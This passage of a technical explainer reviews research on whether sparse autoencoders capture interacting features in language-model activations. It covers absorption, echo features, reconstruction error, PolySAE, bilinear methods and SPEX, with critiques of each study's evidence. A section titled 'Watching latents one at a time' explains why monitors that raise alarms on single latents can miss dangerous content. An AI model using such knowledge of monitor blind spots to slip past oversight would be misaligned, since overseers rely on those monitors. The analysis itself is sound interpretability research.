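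*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) makes the argument about competition for latents without such numbers. In its example, a network has two common features and a rare one, and the sparse autoencoder has three latents. The autoencoder may use one latent for each common feature alone and the third for both together, which leaves none for the rare feature. A larger dictionary may not help, because the two common features may occur together in different proportions, and each proportion can take up another latent.

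Till also suggested checking whether a compound latent's vector is approximately a sum of its parts' vectors. In the additive case above, (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies in the plane of star and coffee. With the interaction, two thirds of the squared length of (1, 1, 2)/√6 lies outside that plane. The test needs good vectors for the parts, and a dictionary full of compounds may not contain them. A poor fit is also ambiguous, like the 45% of variance that the meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues could not explain.

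### Compound latents in a toy network

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) uses data built from known features. Each input had one of two x features and one of two y features, like an object with a colour and a shape, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis and y₁ and y₂ along the other. This step was linear, so the features added exactly.

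Most of the sparse autoencoders' latents nevertheless pointed along the diagonals, which represent pairs such as x₁ with y₁. Changing the learning rate or the weight of the sparsity penalty did not reliably prevent this, and neither did adding Till's proposed penalty on latents with similar directions. The four diagonals are as far apart as the four axis directions, so the added penalty is the same for both sets.

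A commenter objected that the two features in each input of the first dataset always had the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal and nothing in the data identified the axes as the true features. Evan Anders, the first author, largely agreed. In the second dataset the strengths varied independently, and the latents matched the diagonals even better. If the two strengths are a and b, the latent activations needed to rebuild the input add up to a + b along the axes and √2 times the larger of a and b along the diagonals. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and 0.94, so the diagonals have a slightly lower penalty.

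The researchers then gave 75% of the inputs a single feature instead of a pair. By the same calculation, the average totals are now about 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals. More of the sparse autoencoders found the true features, but some did not, even though the true features now had the lower penalty. Training presumably got stuck in a poor solution in those cases.

Two sets of two features are also an unusually hard case, because there are as many pairs as features. With two sets of ten, there are 100 pairs but only 20 features, so each pair is much rarer than either of its features. Anders and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to do better in that case. Earlier toy experiments by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, with many more features and dimensions, had found settings that worked.

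### Splitting and absorption

In 2023 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on a one-layer language model. One with 512 latents had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. One with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in texts about complex analysis and another for "the" in texts about topology and abstract algebra. This is called feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder has several narrower latents in place of a broad one.

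Anthropic suggested that the network's own features might be narrower still. Till thinks it more likely that "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology" are separate features that add, and that larger dictionaries have room for more of their combinations. A third possibility is that the features interact. In a one-layer network, the activations that Anthropic studied affect the scores for the next word almost linearly. If a mathematical context changes what follows "the" in a way that adding two separate effects cannot express, the network needs a vector for the combination, and the narrow latents would correspond to something the network computes.

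Absorption is harder to notice. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested many sparse autoencoders on identifying a token's first letter, a task where the right answer is known for the whole vocabulary. Some latents seemed to detect a particular letter but did not fire on some words beginning with it.

The word "snake" shows how this happens. If (1, 0) represents "starts with s" and (0, 1) represents everything else about the word, a single "snake" latent with the vector (1, 1)/√2 again has a lower penalty than two separate latents. Since "snake" always starts with s, the general "starts with s" latent can stay off for this word without causing any error. Someone who looks at the texts on which the general latent fires will find only words that start with s, and will have no reason to suspect that it misses "snake".

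Absorption can occur without an interaction. If the features add, the "snake" latent's vector still contains the (1, 0) part that the general latent missed, so a probe along (1, 0) will find it in the rebuilt activation. An interaction can make this impossible. Suppose Starbucks were at (0, 1, 2) because the network no longer connects the name with stars. A probe for star would then return 0, however well the sparse autoencoder rebuilt the activation.

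Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary is not enough to prevent absorption. Sparsity does affect a related problem, in which a latent mixes features that often occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that this happens when a sparse autoencoder has too few or too many active latents. Suppose only one latent may be active, and coffee accompanies star half the time. A star latent with the vector (1, 0) has an average squared error of 0.5. The vector (1, 0.5) reduces the error to 0.25, so training mixes some coffee into the star latent. The paper proposes a way to find the right number of active latents, which worked in toy models, and reports that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too few.

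### One concept, several vectors

Matrix binding, the scheme from the section before last that marks each role with its own matrix, would cause a different problem. Wattenberg and Viégas consider activations of the form

z = x + Ay

where x describes one item, y describes a second, and A is a random rotation. Both x and y are sums of a few vectors from the same set v₁, …, vₘ. Multiplying out Ay gives a sum of vectors of the form Avᵢ, so z is a sparse sum of nearly orthogonal vectors from the list

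v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ

A sparse autoencoder that works perfectly will find all 2m vectors. But vᵢ and Avᵢ represent the same concept in different roles. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each concept, and a tree could produce more. Without knowing A, it is hard to tell that two latents with nearly orthogonal vectors represent the same concept.

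Echo features could also explain why the best vector for reading a concept sometimes differs from the best one for steering it, as several studies have reported. Wattenberg and Viégas's example is again a layer that turns tᵢ into tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. If v represents toxic content, then v in the new activation means that the current token is toxic, and Av means that the previous one was.

Suppose someone trains a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". The current token's part of the activation is then never toxic, so the best probe is Av. But the network may rely more on the current token when it chooses the next word. Let v = (1, 0) and Av = (0, 1), so that the activation is (1, 1) when both tokens are toxic, and let the toxicity of the next word be 3 times the first entry plus the second. The toxicity is then 4, and subtracting Av lowers it only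 to 3. The most efficient steering direction is (3, 1), which combines v and Av.

Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative, though they cite a report of a large set of latents for predicted next tokens, which would fit the idea of echo features. Ordinary correlations in the training data can also make a probe's vector a poor choice for steering.

### What the sum leaves out

No current sparse autoencoder rebuilds a language model's activations exactly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error x − x̂ between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ for hundreds of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function fitted to predict the error from x explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder, and about half in a typical case.

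A linear function could not predict the error so well if the error were mostly noise. We would expect it to do so if the error consists of features that the dictionary lacks, because a linear function can approximately read a feature that has its own direction. The linearly predictable part of the error does shrink as dictionaries grow. But in the middle layers, with the number of active latents fixed, the unpredictable part remained about the same share of the activation's variance at every dictionary size. In other layers it fell slightly.

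Engels and colleagues also trained new sparse autoencoders on each part. Those trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and their latents were somewhat harder to interpret. Adding either part back to the rebuilt activation improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. The researchers suspect that the nonlinear part contains few missing features. If it consists of nonlinear functions of features, larger dictionaries may never capture it.

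This nonlinear part is not the same as the error from interactions. In the Starbucks example, a dictionary with only star and coffee latents has an error of (0, 0, 2) for Starbucks and no error for the other three inputs. The error equals the third entry of the activation, so a linear function of the activation predicts it perfectly. An interaction with its own direction therefore counts as linear error. Features that add can also cause nonlinear error. In the first section's example of five directions on a circle, two active features made an inactive one between them look active, and a ReLU passes such mistakes on to the rebuilt activation.

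Engels and colleagues tested whether choosing the strengths better would reduce the unexplained variance. They kept the dictionary vectors but replaced the usual formula for the strengths with a step-by-step search for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. The search was not guaranteed to find the best strengths, but the result suggests that poorly chosen strengths are not the main source of the nonlinear part, and its cause is still unknown.

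Even a small error in the rebuilt activations can make a model's predictions much worse. One popular score compares the increase in loss from inserting the rebuilt activations with the increase from deleting the activations. Suppose the model's loss is 2 normally, 3 with the rebuilt activations and 13 with none. The score is then (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 91%, but the extra loss of 1 means that the probability of the correct next token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7 on (geometric) average. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher and co-author of the critique by Golechha and colleagues, prefers to measure the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss. The best result he knew of, from OpenAI's sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4, corresponded to a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

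### A yellow shovel is still a shovel

If latents stood for features that add, describing an object in more detail should activate more latents and leave the existing ones on. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first confirmed that sparse autoencoders can behave this way. On artificial activations made from 70 known features, wide sparse autoencoders used nearly the same latents for two features together as for the two separately.

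They then gave language models 200 series of sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", with up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active for the bare noun. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. The main results are for a small model, Gemma 3 270M, but the trends were similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

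Absorption could explain some of this, if a latent for yellow tools replaced one for tools. But Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between nearly orthogonal directions is too weak to explain losses this large. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Around 80% of these were now close to their firing threshold rather than strongly suppressed. So part of the instability may come from counting latents as either on or off, which makes a tiny change in strength look like the loss of a feature.

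The result is evidence against reading a set of active latents as a list of an object's properties, but it does not establish that the network's features interact. Adding an adjective also changes the noun's position in the sentence and the word in front of it, so a latent for "follows the word 'a'" should switch off even if all features add perfectly. In sparse autoencoders that always keep the same number of latents active, every new latent must also displace an old one.

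When Bolik and colleagues grouped words by shared latents, the groups matched human categories somewhat less well than groups based on the cosine similarity of ordinary activations. The overlap in latents was also almost unrelated to people's judgments of how typical an example is of its category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird.

### Must a model's features form a dictionary?

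The failures described so far come from interactions, the sparsity penalty or imperfect training. Bushnaq argues that a dictionary can fail even if every feature has one direction and a linear probe can read it. In his example, a model has 50 features for animal attributes, such as size and furriness, and 1,000 for kinds of animal, such as elephant and parrot, all in a 50-dimensional space. The elephant direction is a weighted sum of attribute directions, and the 1,000 animal directions are nearly orthogonal to one another.

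Some parts of the model read the elephant direction in order to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, perhaps to work out whether something fits through a door. Both kinds of feature therefore matter to the model's computation. The activation for an elephant equals the elephant vector, and it also equals the sum of the elephant's attributes. Adding up all the active features would count it twice:

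elephant + (size + furriness + …) = 2 × activation

Halving every strength would correct the sum, but the strengths would then no longer be the quantities that the model reads.

Using only animal features or only attribute features makes part of the model hard to understand. In a dictionary of animals, the part that reads size connects to 1,000 latents, while in a dictionary of attributes, the part that looks up elephants connects to 50. The sparsity penalty leads to the dictionary of animals because a single elephant latent needs a strength of only 1, whereas 50 attributes at about 1/√50 each have a total strength of √50 ≈ 7.1.

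One reader objected that only the attributes are real features here, and that "elephant" is a compound like "blue square". With this coding, the model could not represent an elephant separately from its attributes, so it could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq accepted this but replied that the model still treats the elephant direction specially, and that a description using only attributes hides this. The disagreement is partly about what "feature" means. The objection succeeds if a feature is a basic unit of the representation, but if it is a quantity that the model's computation uses, Bushnaq is right that the list of features and the dictionary can differ. He expects such cases to be common, but the example is hypothetical, and we don't know how often real models work this way.

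### Watching latents one at a time

To monitor a language model for dangerous content, people might choose a latent that seems to represent it and raise an alarm whenever that latent fires. Absorption makes this unreliable, because a latent for explosives could stay off when the text names a particular explosive that has its own latent. If the model uses echo features, the monitor would also need to track every copy of the concept.

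Some features are worrying only in combination. Suppose one latent fires on requests for instructions and another on poisons, each in 1% of texts and independently. If an alarm used the poison latent alone, 99% of its alarms would be false, because only 1% of the texts that mention poison also request instructions. Raising the threshold would not help, because how strongly the poison latent fires is unrelated to whether the text requests instructions.

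The meaning of a latent can also depend on the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on a large share of tokens. Some come in pairs with opposite directions. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked another language model to judge which of the two latents the new text resembled more. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when it saw examples of the two latents from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. The latents may mark whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. In either case, a fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong for most texts.

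Monitoring combinations of latents avoids some of these problems but is a much larger task. A classifier that adds up the strengths of several latents can detect when two of them are active together, if there are examples of the dangerous combination to train it on. Without examples, someone would have to search for the combinations that matter, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs.

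## Can a decomposition method model the interactions directly?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can capture an interaction only by giving it its own latent. PolySAE, a method from Koromilas and colleagues, lets the decoder multiply latents as well as add them. It can represent Starbucks as star, coffee and a product of the two, without a separate latent for the company.

Other researchers look for interactions in other places. An interaction can be in the representation (the activations themselves), the computation (what a layer does with them) or the behaviour (the model's output for a given text). Finding one in the computation or the behaviour does not show that the representation contains one, because a nonlinear layer can create interactions between features that add exactly in the representation.

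### Products in the decoder

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder, which computes the strengths aᵢ, and leaves only the 64 strongest latents on. The decoder has two new kinds of term:

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ + Σ aᵢaⱼpᵢⱼ + Σ aᵢaⱼaₖtᵢⱼₖ

The vector pᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active, and tᵢⱼₖ contributes only when latents i, j and k are all active. If all these vectors are zero, the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

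Storing a separate vector for every combination would be impossible in practice. Besides their 134 million pairs, the 16,384 latents form 733 billion triples, and for GPT-2 Small each vector has 768 entries. The pairs alone would need 103 billion numbers, over 800 times as many as the language model itself has. Koromilas and colleagues therefore use a low-rank factorisation, which builds all the pair vectors from 64 shared ones. Each latent i has 64 learned numbers uᵢ₁, …, uᵢ₆₄, and the decoder uses them to compute 64 weighted sums of the strengths:

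sᵣ = Σ aᵢuᵢᵣ

For each r, the program then adds sᵣ²cᵣ to the rebuilt activation, where cᵣ is one of the 64 shared vectors. Squaring the sum sᵣ multiplies its terms with one another, so every pair of features gets a vector without the program having to store it. Cubing the same sums does this for triples.

A single sum is enough for the Starbucks activations from the previous section. Let s be the strength of star plus the strength of coffee, let c be (0, 0, 1), and let the two latents have the vectors (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1):

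| Input | Sum of latent vectors | s²c | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| star | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| coffee | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Starbucks | (1, 1, −2) | (0, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 2) |

Two latents now rebuild all four activations exactly. But the square also multiplies each latent by itself. A star at strength 2 with no coffee gives (2, 0, 2), which has the same third entry as Starbucks. The decoder could cancel these squared terms with a second sum that subtracts one strength from the other, since (p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq. This would use another of the 64 sums.

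For GPT-2 Small, PolySAE adds about 688,000 numbers to the 25.2 million of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, just under 3% more. Training took 108 minutes instead of 90. Using so few extra numbers means the interactions are not independent of one another. All the pair vectors lie in at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, and a latent that interacts strongly with coffee will tend to interact with latents whose numbers are similar to coffee's. Koromilas and colleagues found that using more than 64 sums did not reduce the reconstruction error. Perhaps the interactions in GPT-2 fit into that few dimensions, or perhaps the products contribute little to the reconstruction however many sums are used.

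### Cleaner latents but no better reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three types of ordinary sparse autoencoder on four language models. PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, the same to the reported precision in two, and lower in three. One would expect a lower error if the products captured interactions that an additive decoder misses. PolySAE includes the ordinary sparse autoencoder as a special case, so with ideal training its error on the training data would not be larger. The increases must come from imperfect training. They were small, and the language models predicted about equally well with either kind of reconstructed activation.

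The main improvement was in probing, where the F1 score rose by about 8 percentage points on average. This score is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. The six tasks included identifying the language of a parliamentary speech and recognising a person's profession from a biography. For each class, the researchers picked the one latent whose average strength differed most between members and non-members and trained a classifier on it alone.

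The table shows the results for the TopK type. The last two columns show the gains that Koromilas and colleagues report when the classifier can use five latents instead of one.

| Model | Error, ordinary | Error, PolySAE | F1 with one latent, ordinary | F1 with one latent, PolySAE | F1 with five, ordinary | F1 with five, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
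| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

With five latents, PolySAE's advantage on GPT-2 Small shrinks from 10.8 points to 2.4, and on Gemma the ordinary sparse autoencoder is 7 points ahead. Over all 12 comparisons, PolySAE's average advantage falls from 8.3 points to 5.5. Part of the improvement therefore comes from PolySAE concentrating the information about a class in fewer latents, which helps anyone who wants to read latents one at a time. The smallest gains are on Gemma, the largest of the four models.

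It is less clear that the products cause the improvement. The classifiers use only the strengths, which the encoder computes without using the products, so the products could help only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns. PolySAE also changes how the ordinary dictionary vectors are built. A shared matrix turns each latent's 768 learned numbers into its dictionary vector, and the first 64 of those numbers are also used for the products. Requiring the 768 columns of these numbers to be orthogonal raised the F1 score on GPT-2 Small from 75.0 to 77.9, but this requirement applies to the linear part as much as to the products. The obvious control would keep this construction and switch off only the products, but none of the published variants does this.

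Koromilas and colleagues also report that the latents' strengths differ 2 to 10 times as much between classes, measured by Wasserstein distance. This distance depends on the scale of the strengths. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, doubling every strength and halving every dictionary vector would double the distance without changing the reconstruction.

### Do the products mean anything?

Three further experiments examine the products more directly. In the first, Koromilas and colleagues measured the strength of each interaction by the length of its pair vector and compared it with how often the two latents fire together. The correlation was only 0.06. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, where they used the covariance of the two latents' strengths instead, the correlation was 0.82. They conclude that the products reflect how meanings combine rather than which words occur together.

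The two figures are hard to compare. Covariance measures how two latents vary together in the text, so it almost has to correlate with how often they fire together. The length of a pair vector depends on the decoder's weights, and random weights would also give a correlation of about zero. The correlation of 0.06 does rule out that the products merely copy the frequencies. However, Koromilas and colleagues are especially interested in pairs that interact strongly but rarely fire together, and for those pairs the training data barely constrain the vector. Much of the vector may be a by-product of the shared sums.

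In the second experiment, Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate the interactions. About 292,000 pairs among the 10,000 most active latents had a noticeable interaction, and they submitted 70,000 of these. For each pair, they gave the model the words that most activate each latent, along with sentences in which both were active. The model rated from 0 to 1 how well each sentence matched the combined concept. Of the submitted pairs, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9, and they count these as concepts that PolySAE adds to its dictionary.

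The 12% is reported without a control. A sentence about gender reassignment surgery will match the combination of "surgery" and "trans" whether or not the decoder multiplies the two latents, because the selection guarantees that both are active. The 12% would be stronger evidence if pairs of latents that fire together equally often but barely interact scored much lower.

In the third experiment, the researchers steered GPT-2 Small toward 27 combined concepts by adding the dictionary vectors of each concept's two latents to the model's activations. They then checked where the target word ranked among the predicted next words. With PolySAE's vectors for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed the prompt "The controversial cross-border pipeline project is called the" with "Keystone XL". With an ordinary sparse autoencoder's vectors it wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline", and without steering it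 named the Trans-Pacific Partnership. PolySAE's vectors improved the target's rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in 3. They did better than the ordinary vectors for 21 of the 27 concepts.

But the steering vector was dᵢ + dⱼ, which leaves out the pair vector pᵢⱼ. In the Starbucks table, this sum would be (1, 1, −2), whose third entry points away from the company. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE's ordinary dictionary vectors steer well, and even that addition works for these combinations. Testing the products would require steering with the pair vector alone, or comparing results with and without it.

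### Feature identity and feature integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, adds products to a sparse autoencoder in a different way. He proposes that activations contain both the identity of features and their "integration", meaning how they combine. "Surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, for example, but with "diagnosis" it suggests anxiety. Like PolySAE, his method describes the representation. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second component to predict its error from the same latents. The second component has a linear part and a part that computes

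½ [(Σ aᵢvᵢ)² − Σ (aᵢvᵢ)²]

where vᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers for latent i, and the squares apply to each entry separately. With two latents this is ½[(p + q)² − p² − q²] = pq, so it leaves out the products of a latent with itself that PolySAE includes.

The second component reduced the reconstruction error by 23%. Its linear part made 95.5% of that correction, and the products made 4.5%. Training everything together reduced the error by 41%. Claflin also measured how far the language model's predictions shift when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones. The linear part alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, and the products alone reduced it by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

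Claflin counts the linear part as integration, but a weighted sum of latents is additive. The sum of two linear decoders that read the same latents is itself a linear decoder. Most of the improvement is therefore evidence that the original sparse autoencoder was not as good as an additive model can be. In the first comparison, that autoencoder had also been cut down to its 250 strongest latents, which raised its error from 0.14 in training to 0.37. Claflin notes that the gains from the two parts largely overlap, which may mean that most combinations are simple.

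To test for an interaction in the model's output, he then trained another sparse autoencoder on the product part and looked for latents that responded differently to four kinds of text, combining formal or informal with emotional or neutral. He fixed the most sensitive of 7,500 latents at various strengths and recorded how the scores of four matching sets of words changed. The formal and neutral set included "therefore", and the informal and emotional set included "totally". The interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant (p = 0.027), while a latent that had not responded to the four kinds of text showed no such pattern.

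This test applies the second difference from the first section to output scores, and it is more direct than any of PolySAE's tests. The result is modest and covers a single latent that Claflin selected for its sensitivity. He could not work out what the latent represents, because the tokens that most activate such latents were closing brackets and words like "that".

### Interactions in the weights

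A network's weights can also show how a layer combines its inputs, provided that the layer is simple enough. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study feedforward layers that compute two weighted sums of the input and multiply them:

g(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ × ⟨v, x⟩

A bilinear layer has many such units. For any direction in its output, one can combine them into a single fixed matrix Q, and the layer's output in that direction is xᵀQx. Each entry of Q measures how strongly two entries of the input interact.

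Suppose that the input is a sum b + f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the vectors of two features and b is everything else. The second difference of the output is then

2f₁ᵀQf₂

and b has dropped out. In a bilinear layer, how much two features interact depends only on the features and the weights. With a ReLU, it would also depend on b, because the rest of the activation determines whether the unit is on. This makes the method a description of the computation. It applies even when the features add perfectly in the layer's input.

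Pearce and colleagues split Q into eigenvectors to make it readable. This rewrites the output as a weighted sum of squares. For example, the product x₁x₂ becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². In networks that recognise handwritten digits, a few eigenvectors per digit kept nearly all of the accuracy, and many looked like parts of the digit, such as the top stroke of a 5. In another test, a network had learned to answer "true" for images similar to a particular "1" or to its negative. One eigenvector was enough to recover this hidden rule from the weights, without any data.

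They also found a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next token after a negation such as "not". Here one can identify the weights that compute the interaction. The analysis still requires meaningful input and output features, which for the language model came from additive dictionaries.

The drawback is that the method requires a model trained with bilinear layers. Q can't be calculated directly from the weights of existing models, because their layers contain a further nonlinear step. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models reach the same loss as standard ones in the same training time, but do slightly worse with the same amount of data.

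### Products of an activation's entries

Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis introduced in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), work with activations from existing models. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues extended the work in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026). In their method, the strength of each latent is a quadratic function of the activation x, written xᵀWx. The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, instead of x itself.

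Such a latent can represent a curved shape as one unit. On the circle of weekdays, it could compute x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the centre, which is the same for all seven days. The position in the plane shows which day it is. An ordinary sparse autoencoder might instead use a separate latent for each day.

The method describes the representation, but it multiplies the activation's entries, not features. Cross terms between features appear even when the features only add. If the activation is x = b + f₁ + f₂, the second difference of xxᵀ is f₁f₂ᵀ + f₂f₁ᵀ, which is never zero for two nonzero vectors, so a useful quadratic latent is not evidence that two features interact in the activation. The table of products also loses the activation's sign, since x and −x have the same products.

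Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. In the most restricted version, each latent squares a single weighted sum. In the second, it combines a few such squares, and in the third, it can combine any number of them. Error fell as the restrictions were loosened, as expected, because each version includes the more restricted ones as special cases. The unrestricted latents spread over most of the available dimensions, which makes them hard to interpret. In the second version, five dimensions were enough to describe most latents, and the researchers could look at their shapes. In one latent, mentions of "drug" lie between those of coffee, smoking and alcohol.

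Dictionaries of quadratic latents still disagree with each other. Among autoencoders that differed only in the weight of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15–50%, although the spaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the language model uses these latents.

### Interactions between words in the input

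A user may care less about activations than about which words in a text led to an answer. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measure interactions of this kind by masking parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model gives it these sentiment scores (the numbers are invented):

| | "fails" masked | "fails" visible |
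|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | 0 | −3 |
| "never" visible | −1 | 3 |

The second difference is 3 − (−3) − (−1) + 0 = 7. A method that gives each word its average effect would assign +2.5 to "never" and +0.5 to "fails". "Fails" then looks slightly positive, although on its own it lowers the score by 3. Popular explanation methods such as SHAP score single words this way and do not capture the double negative.

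Kang and colleagues describe the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. For two words, the term for the pair is a quarter of the second difference, as is the interaction component that Trager and colleagues calculated for king, queen, man and woman. The terms are hard to compute for long texts because there are so many sets. A text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs, 166 million triples and 8 trillion sets of five. Earlier methods could handle only about 20 words.

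SPEX assumes that only a few of these sets matter, and that they are small. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so that each important set leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which presents a follow-up designed to need fewer runs of the model, describes SPEX as the first robust method to reach about 1,000 inputs. SPEX predicted the output for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that treat words separately. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, however, explaining a text with about 1,000 inputs would take tens of thousands of runs.

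SPEX describes a model's behaviour on only one text at a time. It needs no access to the model's weights or activations, so it also works on commercial models. But like the steering test with two vectors, it cannot show where in the model an interaction arises. It also works with pieces of the input rather than features, so it could not separate royalty from gender in "king".

### What the extra flexibility costs

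Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that a latent in PolySAE no longer contributes the same vector in every context. In the Starbucks table, star contributes (1, 0, 0) by itself but (1, 0, 2) when coffee is present. The method is designed to allow this, but a full description of the star latent then has to list the latents it interacts with. With 64 latents active on a token, the decoder adds up 64 vectors for single latents, 2,016 for pairs and 41,664 for triples, not counting products that repeat a latent. Most of these vectors may be negligible, but a reader would have to check that.

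A more general problem is that a flexible enough method can find structure the network does not have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. They then copy a variable's coordinates from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear alignment maps, typically rotations.

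Sutter and colleagues show that if any invertible map is allowed, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be counted, as texts can;
- different inputs always have different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order;
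- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every activation identifies its input, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from the activation, whether or not the network computed them. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly on new examples, even in networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. As the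 model's training progressed, increasingly simple maps were enough. The linear restriction therefore made the test informative, because the result could then depend on what the network had learned.

The theorem does not apply to PolySAE or the bilinear methods, which allow only products of two or three terms. But it is a reason not to treat a more flexible method's better fit as evidence that the network works the way the method assumes. Running PolySAE on a language model with random weights would be a useful check. If the judge found nearly as many meaningful pairs in that model, the product terms would be weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

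### The additive model as an approximation

The results above also support keeping additive methods. In Claflin's model, the products added little to a good linear decoder, and in PolySAE they did not generally reduce the error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet shown a pretrained large language model to use a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. The weekday circles occupy several dimensions but are linear in the sense used there. However, most researchers have searched with linear maps, which makes the lack of nonlinear examples weaker evidence.

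An additive model can fit well even when features interact strongly. In the Starbucks example, the interaction (0, 0, 2) is twice as long as the vector for star or coffee. If all four inputs are equally common, the best additive fit still explains 80% of the variance, because it spreads the interaction over all four inputs and is off by only 0.5 in the third entry of each. The fit has just three vectors, for the constant part, star and coffee, and each means the same thing in every context. This simplicity may be worth the error when the goal is to summarize what a layer contains.

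The same calculation shows that a good average fit can hide a large error on a rare input. If Starbucks is rare, the best additive fit concentrates on the other three inputs, so the explained variance rises towards 100% while the error for Starbucks itself grows towards the full interaction. Koromilas and colleagues designed their product terms for such cases, but training also minimises an average error, to which a rare pair contributes little. When the two relevant features are already known, it is simpler to collect texts with neither, each one alone and both, and to compute the second difference of the average activations. This requires no dictionary, but the four sets of texts must be alike in everything else.
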